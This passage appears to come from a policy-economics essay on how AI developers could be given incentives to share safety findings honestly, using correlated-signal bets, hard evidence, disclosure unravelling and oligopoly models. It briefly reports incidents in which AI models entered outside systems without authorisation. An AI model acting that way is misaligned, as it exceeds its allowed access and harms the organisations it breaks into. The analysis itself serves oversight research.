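Honesty is best in every row. But the narrowest margin is only 0.10, so the mediator must multiply the rewards by about 60 to outweigh a lie worth 6. An honest developer then collects more than 40 on average, whereas Crémer and McLean's bets leave an honest party with nothing on average.

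Correlation can also help solve the problem of findings with several parts. In the earlier two-part illustration, a joint fix was worth a + b − 5 to the holder but was efficient when a + 3b exceeded 8, where b was the risk that the rival shared. A holder with the finding (1, 2.5) needs a payment of 1.5 to accept an efficient fix. But with that payment, a holder with (3.5, 1) gains 1 by claiming to have found (1, 2.5), which leads to an inefficient fix.

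Suppose the rival runs its own test for the shared risk, which detects a problem 80% of the time when b is 2.5 and 20% of the time when b is 1. The mediator can require any holder that reports a high b to accept the bet above, winning 1/3 if the rival's test detects a problem and losing 4/3 otherwise. An honest holder with a b of 2.5 breaks even on average. A holder with a b of 1 that reports a high b expects to lose 1, which cancels its gain from misreporting, and slightly higher stakes would make honesty strictly better. The bet works because the two holders expect different results from the rival's test, even though their preferences among decisions don't distinguish them.

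*Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2004) gives conditions under which a modified Vickrey auction is efficient when signals are correlated and have several parts. This doesn't contradict the Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem, which assumes independence. McLean and Postlewaite's later paper explains that the extra payments get each party to reveal what it knows about the facts that affect everyone. Once those facts are known, only a private-values problem remains, which the ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments can handle. For developers, the facts would be the flaws, and the remaining private information would include each company's repair costs.

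### Who pays for the bets

In the two-developer example, the mediator pays out 2/3 when the reports match and collects 8/3 when they don't. It breaks even on average but needs reserves because the payments don't balance in any single case.

Suppose instead that developers A and B fund each other's bets. Each owes the other 1/3 when their reports match and 4/3 when they differ. These debts always cancel, so the bets give neither developer an incentive to be honest. *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2008) describes the general problem. A party that funds another's bet can "rig the lottery" by misreporting, which makes the other's honest report look false and lets the funder collect the penalty.

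They prove that two conditions together overcome this. One is Crémer and McLean's. The other, which they call identifiability, applies to any pattern of reports that differs from what honesty would produce. For each such pattern, there must be at least one party and one report that the party could not have made dishonestly if everyone else was telling the truth. The mediator can then pay the proceeds of any penalty to a party that it knows did not cause the discrepancy.

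With two parties, identifiability and Crémer and McLean's condition never hold together, because the first requires the parties' signals to be independent and the second fails when they are. With three or more parties, both conditions almost always hold, as long as no party has more possible signals than the others have combinations of signals. The exception is a group of three parties with two possible signals each, where both hold for 87.5% of the possible probability distributions.

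A third developer, C, shows what changes. Suppose each pair of results still agrees with probability 0.8. All three then agree 70% of the time, and each developer is the odd one out 10% of the time. The rule is that whoever is the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. An honest developer pays 2 with probability 0.1 and receives 1 with probability 0.2, so it breaks even. A developer that lies becomes the odd one out whenever the other two agree with its real result, and expects

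−2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2 = −1.2

The payments sum to zero in every case, and no outsider adds money.

When both conditions hold, Kosenok and Severinov's mechanism can carry out any decision rule that produces a total gain on average, including the efficient one. Every party is willing to join after seeing its own signal, the budget always balances, and the group can divide the expected gain however it likes. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out this combination when signals are independent. If either condition fails, there are some preferences for which no efficient mechanism has these properties, though one may still exist for others.

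Two developers that want to exchange findings therefore have a reason to bring in a third party with information of its own, such as another developer or a government institute that runs its own tests. A third party with nothing to report could still help by acting as the bank, but it would have to carry the risk.

### When the others nearly know already

A developer can do little damage by lying about something the others can work out without its report. McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, call the relevant quantity a party's informational size. This is roughly how far the party can expect to move the group's best estimate of the facts by changing its report when everyone else is honest.

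Their 2015 paper connects this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. If the payments take account of everyone's reports, a lie can gain a party at most

2M(n − 1)Δ

where M is the largest amount that any decision could be worth to a party, n is the number of parties and Δ measures how far the lie shifts the estimated probabilities. If each party's information is redundant once the others have pooled theirs, Δ is zero and the mechanism is truthful for every combination of signals, even with interdependent values. If Δ is usually small, a small scoring-rule reward covers the remaining temptation. McLean and Postlewaite require informational size to be small relative to the differences between the beliefs that different signals produce, because those differences determine how strongly a given reward favours honesty.

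Suppose a shared component is equally likely to have a flaw or not, and each developer runs a separate test that is right 90% of the time. One developer's report determines whether a flaw is more likely than not only if the other developers' reports are evenly split. That happens 18% of the time with two other developers, about 5% with four, and about 0.15% with ten. As the group grows, informational size falls so quickly that even the developers' total reward shrinks towards zero.

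With only a handful of developers, one lie can therefore matter fairly often, though a group of five is much better than a group of three. The larger difficulty is that these figures apply only when developers run separate tests of the same thing. If all five use the same evaluator, their reports contain only as much information as one test, and a developer that also runs its own test may be the only one able to correct a mistake. Some findings are available to only one developer from the start. For example, no other company could have told Anthropic's customers or rivals what Anthropic's researchers learned by examining the internal activity of its models.

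The 2015 model also assumes that, payments aside, no decision leaves any party worse off than doing nothing. This holds in an auction, where the worst outcome is to win nothing. But a developer with a large exposure cost can be worse off if a decision reveals its finding, so the model's guarantee that every party will want to take part does not apply to that developer.

### Limits on what a developer can pay

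The high stakes are a practical obstacle when findings are weakly correlated. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), an earlier paper by Robert showed that Crémer and McLean's result fails if the parties have limited liability or are risk-averse.

Suppose a developer would gain 6 by lying. If results agree 80% of the time, the bet pays 2 on a match and charges 8 on a mismatch. If they agree only 55% of the time, it pays 27 and charges 33, and an honest developer loses the 33 nearly half the time. A developer that could pay no more than 9 would be deterred only if results agreed at least 75% of the time.

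The mediator can avoid charges by paying only for matching reports. To deter the same lie, it would have to pay 10 per match at 80% agreement and 60 at 55%. An honest developer would receive an average of 8 in the first case and 33 in the second, and an outsider would have to fund these payments.

Large technology companies could afford bigger stakes than start-ups, but the stakes would have to be highest for the findings that developers most want to hide. Developers may be risk-averse because of office politics as much as finance. A safety team that had reported honestly would sometimes have to explain to its directors why the company owed a large penalty, and outsiders might see the penalty as evidence of a lie. Spreading the stakes over many small tests would reduce both problems, since an honest developer's wins and losses would mostly cancel over a year.

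### Collusion and leaks

The bets assume that the other developer is honest, but the two may both do better by being dishonest. In the first illustration, honest developers break even. If both always report that they found nothing, their reports always match, each collects 1/3 every time, and both keep their findings private. They don't need to conspire, because each does best by reporting that it found nothing if it expects the other to do the same.

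With three developers, the mechanism is vulnerable to a different scheme. If B and C agree to always report no flaw, an honest A will be the only one reporting a flaw whenever it finds one. A then loses 1 on average, and the other two gain 0.5 each. A's best response is to stop reporting flaws too.

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, worked out the best mechanism for providing a public good when the parties have positively correlated private information and can collude secretly. This mechanism is not fully efficient, but it comes close when the correlation is almost perfect. In the theory without collusion, full efficiency is impossible in many cases when the parties' information is independent, but the slightest correlation makes it possible. Laffont and Martimort show that the possibility of collusion removes this implausible jump, so that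 a weak correlation brings only a small improvement.

Developers that share an evaluator are likely to have strongly correlated findings, which should help a mechanism that rewards honesty by comparing their reports. But a shared evaluator also gives them a common contact, and the few companies that build frontier models already talk to each other about safety, so they could agree to stay silent. The mechanism would therefore need some check from outside the group, such as a test by a party that doesn't benefit from their silence.

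Leaks can do similar damage without any agreement. McLean and Postlewaite point out that if honesty is best only on average, parties have a reason to find out the others' signals before they report. In the two-developer bet, suppose A has found a flaw and learns that B will report none. A now loses 4/3 by reporting honestly and earns 1/3 by reporting falsely, so lying leaves A better off by 5/3. The mediator would therefore need to collect sealed reports before the developers or their evaluator discussed the results. But the warnings that reached Irregular and OpenAI in July 2026 were useful, and a rule that delayed them to protect the bets could have left victims exposed for longer.

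### What the mediator has to know

To set fair stakes, the mediator has to know how often honest results agree. If it assumes a rate of 0.8 when the true rate is 0.6, an honest developer loses 1/3 on average and a liar loses 2/3. Honesty is still better than lying, but by 1/3 instead of 1, and every developer would rather not take part.

Such errors could easily single out one company. Suppose A and B share an evaluator and their results agree 95% of the time, while C uses a different one and agrees with each of them only 55% of the time. Under the odd-one-out rule, an honest C expects to lose 0.80 and the other two expect to gain 0.40 each. Payments adjusted for the shared evaluator would correct this, but the mediator would have to know about it and estimate its effect.

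Data for such estimates are scarce. Incidents like those in Irregular's tests are rare, and nobody can measure how often developers agree about a dangerous capability that has just appeared. Repeated tests for familiar problems, such as known types of jailbreak, would be the easiest place to start.

McLean and Postlewaite (2024), in *Information Requirements for Mechanism Design*, consider the case where nobody knows how accurate the signals are, including the parties who hold them. This makes their earlier payments impossible to calculate. They propose instead that each bidder first report which of two states its signal favours, and that only those who reported the majority view enter the auction. Bidders want to be in the majority, and when there are many bidders the majority is nearly always right, so honest reporting is approximately the best strategy. They guarantee only that a good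 equilibrium exists, and there may also be worse ones.

There are too few frontier developers for this approach to work. The mechanism would also exclude a company that had found a real flaw all the others had missed, because that company would be in the minority.

Bets share this weakness to some extent, because they reward a developer for matching the other reports, not for being right. Suppose a shared evaluator has told A and B that their models are clean, but A's own staff have since found a flaw in its model. A now thinks there is a 90% chance that B will report a clean result. In the first illustration's bet, A expects to gain 0.17 by reporting that its model is clean and to lose 1.17 by reporting the flaw. In principle, the mediator could offer a separate bet for this kind of finding if the finding changes what A expects B to report. But if the flaw comes from A's own training and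 implies nothing about B's model, it does not change what A expects, so no bet on B's report can get A to reveal it.

### Equal findings and unequal exposure costs

Two developers can hold the same finding and expect the same reports from others but lose different amounts by disclosing it, for example because only one would face a lawsuit. Suppose disclosure would cost one developer 1 and the other 5. A mediator that wants both to take part has to pay each of them 5, and no bet on other developers' findings can recover the extra 4 from the developer with the lower cost.

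Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, showed that this limit is general. The results in which correlation removes the parties' information rents depend on an unstated assumption that a party's beliefs about the others uniquely determine its own preferences. He gives an example of a public good that depends on voluntary contributions, where even strong correlation does not help without that assumption.

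Earlier work had suggested that correlation is generically enough, meaning enough in all but exceptional cases. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this conclusion depends on which probability distributions one counts as possible. If a mixture of two possible distributions is also possible, the distributions that satisfy the assumption become the exceptions, because mixing in even a small chance that parties with the same beliefs have different preferences breaks it.

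*Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* replies that the assumption is generic in a different, topological sense. The proof requires that the parties form beliefs about a rich enough set of things and derive those beliefs from the information they have. For developers, this would mean that a company's exposure cost affects what it expects of others. A company that faces a lawsuit might, for example, think it slightly more likely that its competitors will face one too. A mediator could then add a bet on the competitors' reported legal troubles. But a slight difference in beliefs requires very high stakes, so the limits on what a developer can pay apply here too.

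Neither side of this debate has measured how often beliefs determine preferences in practice. The assumption that they do seems doubtful for developers, because the cost of exposure depends on contracts, finances and pending legal cases that may have little to do with test results. Even if the assumption fails, a mediator with outside money can still use bets to obtain honest findings and then make efficient decisions, as long as the findings themselves are correlated. But it may be unable to balance the budget while keeping every developer willing to take part.

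### Overlapping findings

Strong correlation makes reports easier to check, but it can also mean there is less to share. Suppose A and B test for one flaw in a component they both use, and a developer that learns of the flaw avoids a harm of 10. Sharing prevents this harm only if one has found the flaw and the other has missed it. If their results agree 95% of the time, sharing prevents an average harm of 0.5. This rises to 2 at 80% agreement and to 4.5 at 55%, where the bets are much harder to run.

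The source of the correlation matters as much as its strength. If five developers run independent tests that are each right 90% of the time, any two of them agree 82% of the time, and taking the majority result cuts the chance of error from 10% to about 0.9%. If all five rely on a single evaluator with the same accuracy, their findings always agree, which makes a false report easy to detect, but their pooled conclusion is still wrong 10% of the time. A pool that wanted both honest reports and better information would therefore benefit from paying different evaluators to examine the same problem.

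Overlap also depends on timing. If B has not yet searched its records, news of an incident at A can make a search worthwhile, as the common-fault calculation showed. But B's report can be used to check A's only if B has already searched. To keep A honest, the mediator would have to make B carry out a review that costs 10 and is worth 5.9, an expected loss of 4.1, and could no longer use A's report to guide B's decision.

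The mediator could reduce this waste by ordering B to search first in only one case out of ten, chosen at random after A has reported. The expected loss from unnecessary reviews would fall to 0.41 per case, but the stakes of the bet would have to be ten times as high. If A reported no incident, it would then receive about 0.9 if a search of B's records found nothing and pay about 25 if the search found an incident.

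## Hard evidence, withholding and the incentive to test

In the results so far, a party could report any signal it liked, and only payments gave it a reason to be honest. Developers often have less freedom to lie, since a developer that reports a jailbreak can demonstrate it, and a complete log of a break-in is difficult to invent. Such information is called hard evidence, meaning that its holder can withhold it but cannot forge it. Hard evidence solves several of the earlier problems, but a developer can still hide what it has found or avoid testing.

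### Paying for a finding that the holder can prove

In the lemons illustration, disclosing a finding of severity t cost the holder t and gained the receiver 1.5t, with t uniform between 0 and 1, and no price worked. Now suppose that an outside verifier can confirm t, and that everyone knows disclosure costs the holder exactly t. The receiver promises in advance to pay t for any finding the verifier confirms. The holder then breaks even and can share every finding, while the receiver keeps 0.5t. No outsider adds money, and neither company regrets signing, whatever the test reveals. If the receiver pays 1.1t instead, the holder gains 0.1t by disclosing and the receiver still keeps 0.4t.

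The payment rises with severity, so the holder has no reason to show only part of its log. It also cannot exaggerate. The companies need the verifier because a receiver that had already read the finding could refuse to pay.

Evidence also helps with findings that have several parts. In the earlier two-part illustration, a joint fix gave the holder a + b − 5 and the rival 2b − 3, and no payment could separate the cases where the fix was efficient from the rest. If the holder can prove b, the rival can pay the holder 2b − 3, the rival's whole gain. The holder then wants the fix exactly when a + 3b is above 8, which is the efficient rule, and nobody has to verify a. When b is below 1.5, the payment is negative, meaning the holder pays the rival, so the holder would rather not show its evidence. The mediator can deal with this by treating an unproved b as zero, which makes the holder's charge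 for a fix as large as possible.

### Private costs and proofs that reveal too much

The price of t works only if t is the whole exposure cost. Suppose disclosure also costs the holder an amount k that only it knows, perhaps because of a lawsuit that only its own lawyers can assess, and k is uniform between 0 and 0.5. For a finding with a verified severity of 0.8, sharing is worthwhile when k is below 0.4, which happens 80% of the time. A price of 1.2, the receiver's full gain, would lead the holder to share in all of these cases but leave the receiver with no net gain. A receiver that could set the price would offer 1.0. The holder would then share only 40% of the time, and the two companies would get three-quarters of the possible gains.

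If only the receiver knows part of its gain, nobody else knows the price that equals its full gain. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem then applies again to the companies' bargain, even though the verifier has confirmed the finding.

Evidence can also reveal more than the finding. A log that proves a break-in may show how the developer builds its agents. If this adds a fixed 0.2 to the developer's loss from exposure, sharing is worthwhile only for findings with severity above 0.4, and the average gain falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A verifier that read the whole log and certified only the finding's severity would prevent most of this drop, but the receiver often needs the details to repair its own systems.

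### Revealing only if the others do

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study parties that can make their disclosures depend on what the others have committed to do. In their main example, which concerns war, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak.

Suppose a strong army would win 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and each side would lose 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. If the first country thinks the chance that the second has a strong army is below two-thirds, it does best to offer 0.2, which a weak country accepts and a strong one rejects. A strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, and would then be offered 0.6. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point, and an attack there would take 0.2 from the country.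 That would leave it with 0.4, so it fights instead, which gives it an expected 0.6 and the first country 0.2. Both do better if the strong country can admit inspectors on condition that the first has already bound itself to offer 0.7 and not to attack the weak point. The strong country then gets 0.7 and the first gets 0.3.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version. Each party submits a commitment that specifies what it will do, and to whom it will reveal its information, depending on the others' commitments. Parties with matching commitments reveal their information to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one party submits something else, the rest keep their information from it and act together to punish it. The parties can then reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each of them, once it knows its own information, at least as much as it could expect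 under the harshest such punishment. The outcome doesn't have to be truthful in the earlier sense, because a party can hide its information but not misstate it.

For developers, the equivalent contract would let a rival see the full log only after agreeing to use nothing in it except the flaw. But the rival's staff can't forget what they have read, and a breach would be hard to prove. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their results as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes may be impractical because they require the parties to reveal their strategies or source code. Developers also have few ways to punish a company that refuses to sign, other than excluding it from the arrangement.

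A simpler version would need only a trusted verifier. The earlier two-member pool collapsed because developers with severe findings stayed out. Each developer could instead deposit its finding with the verifier, who would release both only if each developer would gain more from the other's finding than it would lose by disclosing its own. If severities were independent and uniformly distributed, and there were no payments, an exchange would happen one time in three and produce about 41% of the possible gains. If each developer also paid for the other's finding according to its verified severity, every exchange would go ahead.

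### Why silence can count as bad news

Developers may also disclose without payment if silence makes them look worse. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent about the number of apples in a box but cannot lie. A customer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the customer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

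Now suppose each developer has a test result for its model's safety, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and wants customers to believe the result is high. If only developers with results above 0.9 published them, customers would estimate a silent developer's result at 0.45, the average of the rest. Everyone above 0.45 would then publish too, and the estimate for a silent developer would fall to 0.225. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with a result of zero had nothing to gain by publishing.

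Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, as long as the buyer responds sensibly to what is shown and can tell when something is being held back. Milgrom also finds that when the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A customer who reads only five of a developer's 50 safety results should therefore expect the developer to show the best five.

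Unravelling depends on readers who can reward or punish the developer. In the lemons illustration, the receiver's low opinion of a silent holder does the holder no harm. Customers, insurers and regulators have more influence, and their suspicion of a silent developer changes how much it loses by disclosing. If customers already assume the worst about a silent developer, disclosing can't damage its reputation further, but the developer still loses whatever rivals gain from the technical details.

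A loss of that second kind stops the unravelling early. In Smith's model in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, disclosure costs a firm a fixed amount c. The firm publishes only results above a threshold T, where T − c equals the average of all results below T. If results are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, T is 2c, so the firm withholds every result below 0.2 when c is 0.1, and withholds everything when c is 0.5 or more.

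Real readers may also be too trusting of silence. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and the other participants were not suspicious enough of their silence. Professional buyers and regulators may do better, but they have little experience with a new kind of AI risk.

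### Developers that may have nothing to report

Unravelling fails for a different reason if a silent developer might not have run the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove having none. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot tell them apart from managers with no news.

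Let p be the chance that a developer has not tested its model. Customers put a silent developer at the average of everyone who is silent, which includes the untested, with an average of 0.5, and the tested with results below the threshold T. A developer whose result is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and hiding it, so

T = [p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

which gives T = √p / (1 + √p). If half of all developers have tested, T is 0.414, and developers hide every result below that.

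| Chance that a developer has tested | Results it hides | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.487 | 5% |
| 50% | Below 0.414 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.091 | 90% |

Even if customers are 99% sure that a developer has tested, the developer can hide the worst 9% of results, which are the ones other developers most need to hear. An outside evaluator could prevent this without publishing any results, by confirming which tests each developer had run. Customers would then treat silence about a completed test as bad news again. Irregular had this kind of knowledge about its own customers' tests in the summer of 2026.

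Fines for hiding results are a less reliable remedy. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* finds that raising the penalty, or the chance of detection, can make sellers disclose less often. The 50% case shows one way this could happen. Suppose a developer that hides a bad result expects to refund half of what its customers overpaid. It keeps the other half, so hiding is still profitable. Because customers can expect a refund if they have been misled, they will pay more for a silent developer's product, and the threshold rises from 0.414 to 0.449. If the same amount went to a regulator, the threshold would stay at 0.414. Only a penalty larger than the whole overpayment would make the developer publish.

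### Decisions when only some parties have evidence

A pool or a regulator may have to make decisions when only some developers can prove their situation. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, study a decision-maker who cannot use payments. In their simplest case, several parties want one indivisible good, and each party may or may not be able to prove how valuable it would be to give it the good.

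Suppose two developers each want an outside testing team's only free week. Each developer's need is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Developer A can prove its need 10% of the time and B 50% of the time. If neither offers proof, the decision-maker should estimate A's need at 0.487 and B's at 0.414, by the same calculation as in the table. The best rule makes A the favoured party, so A gets the week unless B proves a need above 0.487. If B does, the week goes to whichever developer has proved the greater need.

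Ben-Porath and colleagues prove two properties of this rule for a wider class of problems. First, each party does best to be honest and show all its evidence, whatever the others know or say. Second, the decision-maker gains nothing by committing to a rule beforehand. A commitment could draw out evidence that a developer's need is low only by giving that developer a better chance of getting the week, but the decision-maker wants that evidence in order to give the week to someone else.

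The result assumes that the parties' information is independent and that each party's evidence bears only on the value of serving that party. A flaw in a shared component breaks both assumptions. Commitment also becomes valuable again if the parties can spend money to change the facts they will later prove. In *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, Preusser (2022) studies a decision-maker who must accept or reject a proposal whose merits the proposer can influence at a cost. A decision-maker who can't commit to a rule in advance typically does no better than one with no information. The best rule to commit to sometimes rejects good proposals and accepts bad ones. Similarly, a regulator that approved every model that barely cleared a safety threshold would give developers no reason to aim higher.

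When developers know each other's situation but the mediator does not, evidence can remove the bad equilibria that some earlier mechanisms had. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2021) shows how a mediator can ensure that every equilibrium produces the right decision, provided the evidence can distinguish situations that call for different decisions. Payments are only a threat that nobody has to carry out in equilibrium, and with three or more parties they can be designed to sum to zero. The companies that used Irregular's faulty environment might have known each other's situation after they had all heard the news, but not before.

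### Whether anyone will look

The analysis above takes the finding as given, but developers choose how much to test. In the running example with evidence, a price of t leaves the holder with no gain, so it has no reason to run a test that costs 0.1, even though a shared finding is worth 0.25 more on average than it costs to disclose. At a price of 1.2t, the holder expects to gain 0.1 before the cost of the test, so it will skip any test that costs more.

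At a price of 1.5t, the holder collects the full 0.25 and so tests exactly when testing is worthwhile. To give the receiver a share, the holder can pay a fixed fee before the test. With a fee of 0.07 and a test that costs 0.1, the holder expects to gain 0.08 and the receiver 0.07. Like the earlier advance fees, this fee works only if the companies sign before the holder knows anything about what it will find.

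Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, show that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism always leads parties with private values both to gather the right amount of information in secret and to make efficient decisions with it. No mechanism can do both in general when values are common, meaning that the parties' gains depend on the same facts.

Parties may then gather too much information, as Bergemann, Shi and Valimaki (2008) show in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions* for bidders who each value an object at their own signal plus a fraction of everyone else's. Say that A and B again compete for the testing team's week, and each values it at its own signal plus half the other's. Each signal is uniform between 0 and 1, and neither company knows its own yet. If A learns its signal, it wins when the signal is above 0.5 and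 gains the amount above 0.5, for an average gain of 0.125. But a higher signal for A also makes the week more valuable to B, which has to go without it, so the two companies together gain only 0.0625 on average. If learning the signal costs 0.1, A pays for it even though the two together would be better off if it did not.

Every developer can use a warning, unlike the testing team's week, which only one company can have, so developers are more likely to test too little than too much. Suppose a test costs 12 and would spare each of two developers a harm of 10. The test is worth 20 to them together, but neither will run it alone if it has to give away the result, because it would gain only 10. Bergemann and colleagues note a related case in auctions, where one party's information can help decide which of two others should get the object, even though that information is worth nothing to the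 party that gathers it.

If the mediator knew exactly how the signals were correlated, bets like those in the previous section could in theory correct both errors.

A developer that tests its model also chooses the test. *Test Design* finds that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the passing standard. If an AI model passed an easy test, other developers would learn very little about what a determined attacker could get it to do.

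### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A law requiring developers to publish whatever they find could discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

In the earlier example of safety results, suppose a test costs 0.05 and customers cannot see whether a developer has run it. If disclosure is voluntary, every developer tests. Customers expect this and assume a silent developer's result was zero, so a developer that tests and publishes gets 0.5 on average, or 0.45 after paying for the test, while one that stays silent gets nothing. If nobody tested, customers would value every developer at 0.5. That situation would not last, because one developer could test secretly and publish only a result above 0.5, gaining 0.125 on average, which is more than the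 test costs.

Under a strict duty to disclose, customers believe a developer that says it has not tested, because it would have had to publish any result. This removes the suspicion that made testing worthwhile. Customers value the developer at 0.5 without a test, and testing would bring it 0.5 on average minus the cost of 0.05, so it doesn't test.

In this example the developers are better off under the duty, since the test only changed what customers would pay. But the loss of testing matters if the result would help someone avoid harm. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) describes a 1994 result by Steven Shavell in which mandatory disclosure leads sellers to investigate as much as they should, and voluntary disclosure does not. Bar-Gill and Porat show that this result holds when seller and buyer start with the same information, but fails when sellers know more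 than buyers before investigating, as AI developers surely do. Shavell's sellers also collect the value of the information through the price of what they sell, while a developer whose warning protects a rival's customers isn't paid for it.

Enforcing disclosure involves a similar trade-off. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a firm that can withhold its results at the risk of a fine. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information, so the best policy may tolerate some withholding. Developers have their own reasons to test, since an undetected flaw can harm them too. Enforced disclosure therefore probably reduces testing less than it does in the models. The reduction should be largest for tests whose results would mainly help others or prompt the regulator to intervene.

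A duty to test would address the problem more directly than a duty to disclose, but the law would have to specify the tests. The law could at most require a certain amount of effort to look for capabilities that nobody has thought of yet.

### Which findings developers can prove

Grossman distinguishes claims that anyone can check, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box, from claims too imprecise to check, such as a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. The findings in this table differ widely in how easily they can be checked. The classification is a judgement, based partly on the incidents of 2026.

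| Finding | Can the developer prove it? | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical attack on a cipher | Yes, since experts can check the argument | How soon someone could use it |
| A jailbreak that works | Yes, until the developer repairs the model | How much harm it would cause |
| A break-in at an outside organisation | Usually, if its records match the victim's | Whether the log is complete |
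| A model's success at a dangerous task | Only to someone who can run the model | Whether real conditions would be harder |
| A search that found no incidents | Only in part | Whether the search missed any |
| The cause of an incident | Rarely | Most of it |
| The absence of a dangerous capability | No | Whether better methods would draw it out |

In Anthropic's incidents, the company could prove that its models had entered outside systems, but its explanation of why they had done so was a judgement, which it later changed.

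Its first report of a completed search also shows how weak negative evidence can be. An auditor sampling the 141,006 runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the six that mattered. The auditor also could not have found the January incident that the review missed.

Developers can therefore often prove that a danger exists but can seldom prove that it does not. This undermines disclosure without payment, because unravelling begins with the safest developers proving how safe they are. If they can't prove it, customers have no reason to treat silence as a bad sign. A payment for proven flaws requires only proof that developers can supply, although someone still has to assign a value to t, and the severity of a flaw is partly a matter of judgement.

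## How competition changes what a shared finding is worth

The earlier sections assumed that each developer gains a fixed amount from receiving a finding and loses a fixed amount through exposure when it discloses one. Between competitors, both amounts depend on what the companies do after the exchange. A warning might lead a rival to delay a release, or help it bring out a better product a month later. Economists who study oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, have worked out how one firm's information changes its rivals' behaviour and when a firm gains from sharing it.

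### What is uncertain, and how the firms compete

Suppose firms A and B make identical products at no cost, and each decides how much to produce. The price is 18 minus their total output if demand is strong and 6 minus their total output if it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and only A knows which it is. If A keeps quiet, B produces 4, while A produces 7 when demand is strong and 1 when it is weak. If A tells B, each produces 6 when demand is strong and 2 when it is weak.

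The uncertainty could instead be about A's cost. Everyone knows that demand is strong and that B's unit cost is 6, but only A knows whether its own unit cost is 0 or 12. If A keeps quiet, the outputs are the same as before, with A producing 7 when its cost is low and 1 when it is high. If A tells B its cost, A produces 8 and B produces 2 when that cost is low, and A produces nothing and B produces 6 when it is high.

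| | A's average profit | B's average profit | Consumers' average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet, in either case | 25 | 16 | 36.5 | 77.5 |
| A discloses demand | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| A discloses its cost | 32 | 20 | 34 | 86 |

A loses 5 by disclosing demand, because B then expands when the market is most profitable. B gains only 4, so no payment from B could persuade A to share. In the lemons illustration, sharing always left the two companies better off in total, but here competition leaves them worse off by 1. Consumers would gain 3.5, so disclosure would still benefit society overall. Disclosing cost information helps both companies, because production shifts to whichever is cheaper, but consumers lose 2.5. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found the same pattern for industry-wide agreements to share cost data, which raise expected profits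 and total welfare but lower consumers' expected gain.

The results also depend on whether firms compete by choosing quantities or prices. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, studied uncertain demand, and Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, studied uncertain costs. For two firms whose products are substitutes, the best policy is the same whatever the other firm does:

| What is uncertain | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
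|---|---|---|
| Demand for both firms' products | Conceal | Share |
| Each firm's own costs | Share | Conceal |

When firms compete by choosing quantities, a firm that expects its rival to expand usually wants to cut back, so firm A prefers that its rival B not know demand is strong. When they compete by setting prices, a firm usually wants to follow a rival's increase, so A benefits if B learns that demand is strong and charges more. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) showed that concealment is the only equilibrium when several firms choose quantities under uncertain demand.

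Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, traced most of these results to a few common principles. Currarini and Feri explain in their survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, that a firm always gains by telling rivals about its own profitability. It gains by telling rivals about their own profitability if the firms' choices tend to move together, and loses if they tend to move in opposite directions. Gal-Or's case of uncertain costs and price competition is an exception, because a rival's price affects how many units a firm sells and therefore its total costs. The survey's profit formula leaves out this link.

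A pool is easier to sustain than one-way disclosure. When n firms are uncertain about the same demand and choose quantities, pooling raises their profits if

ε/δ < 2/(n + 1)

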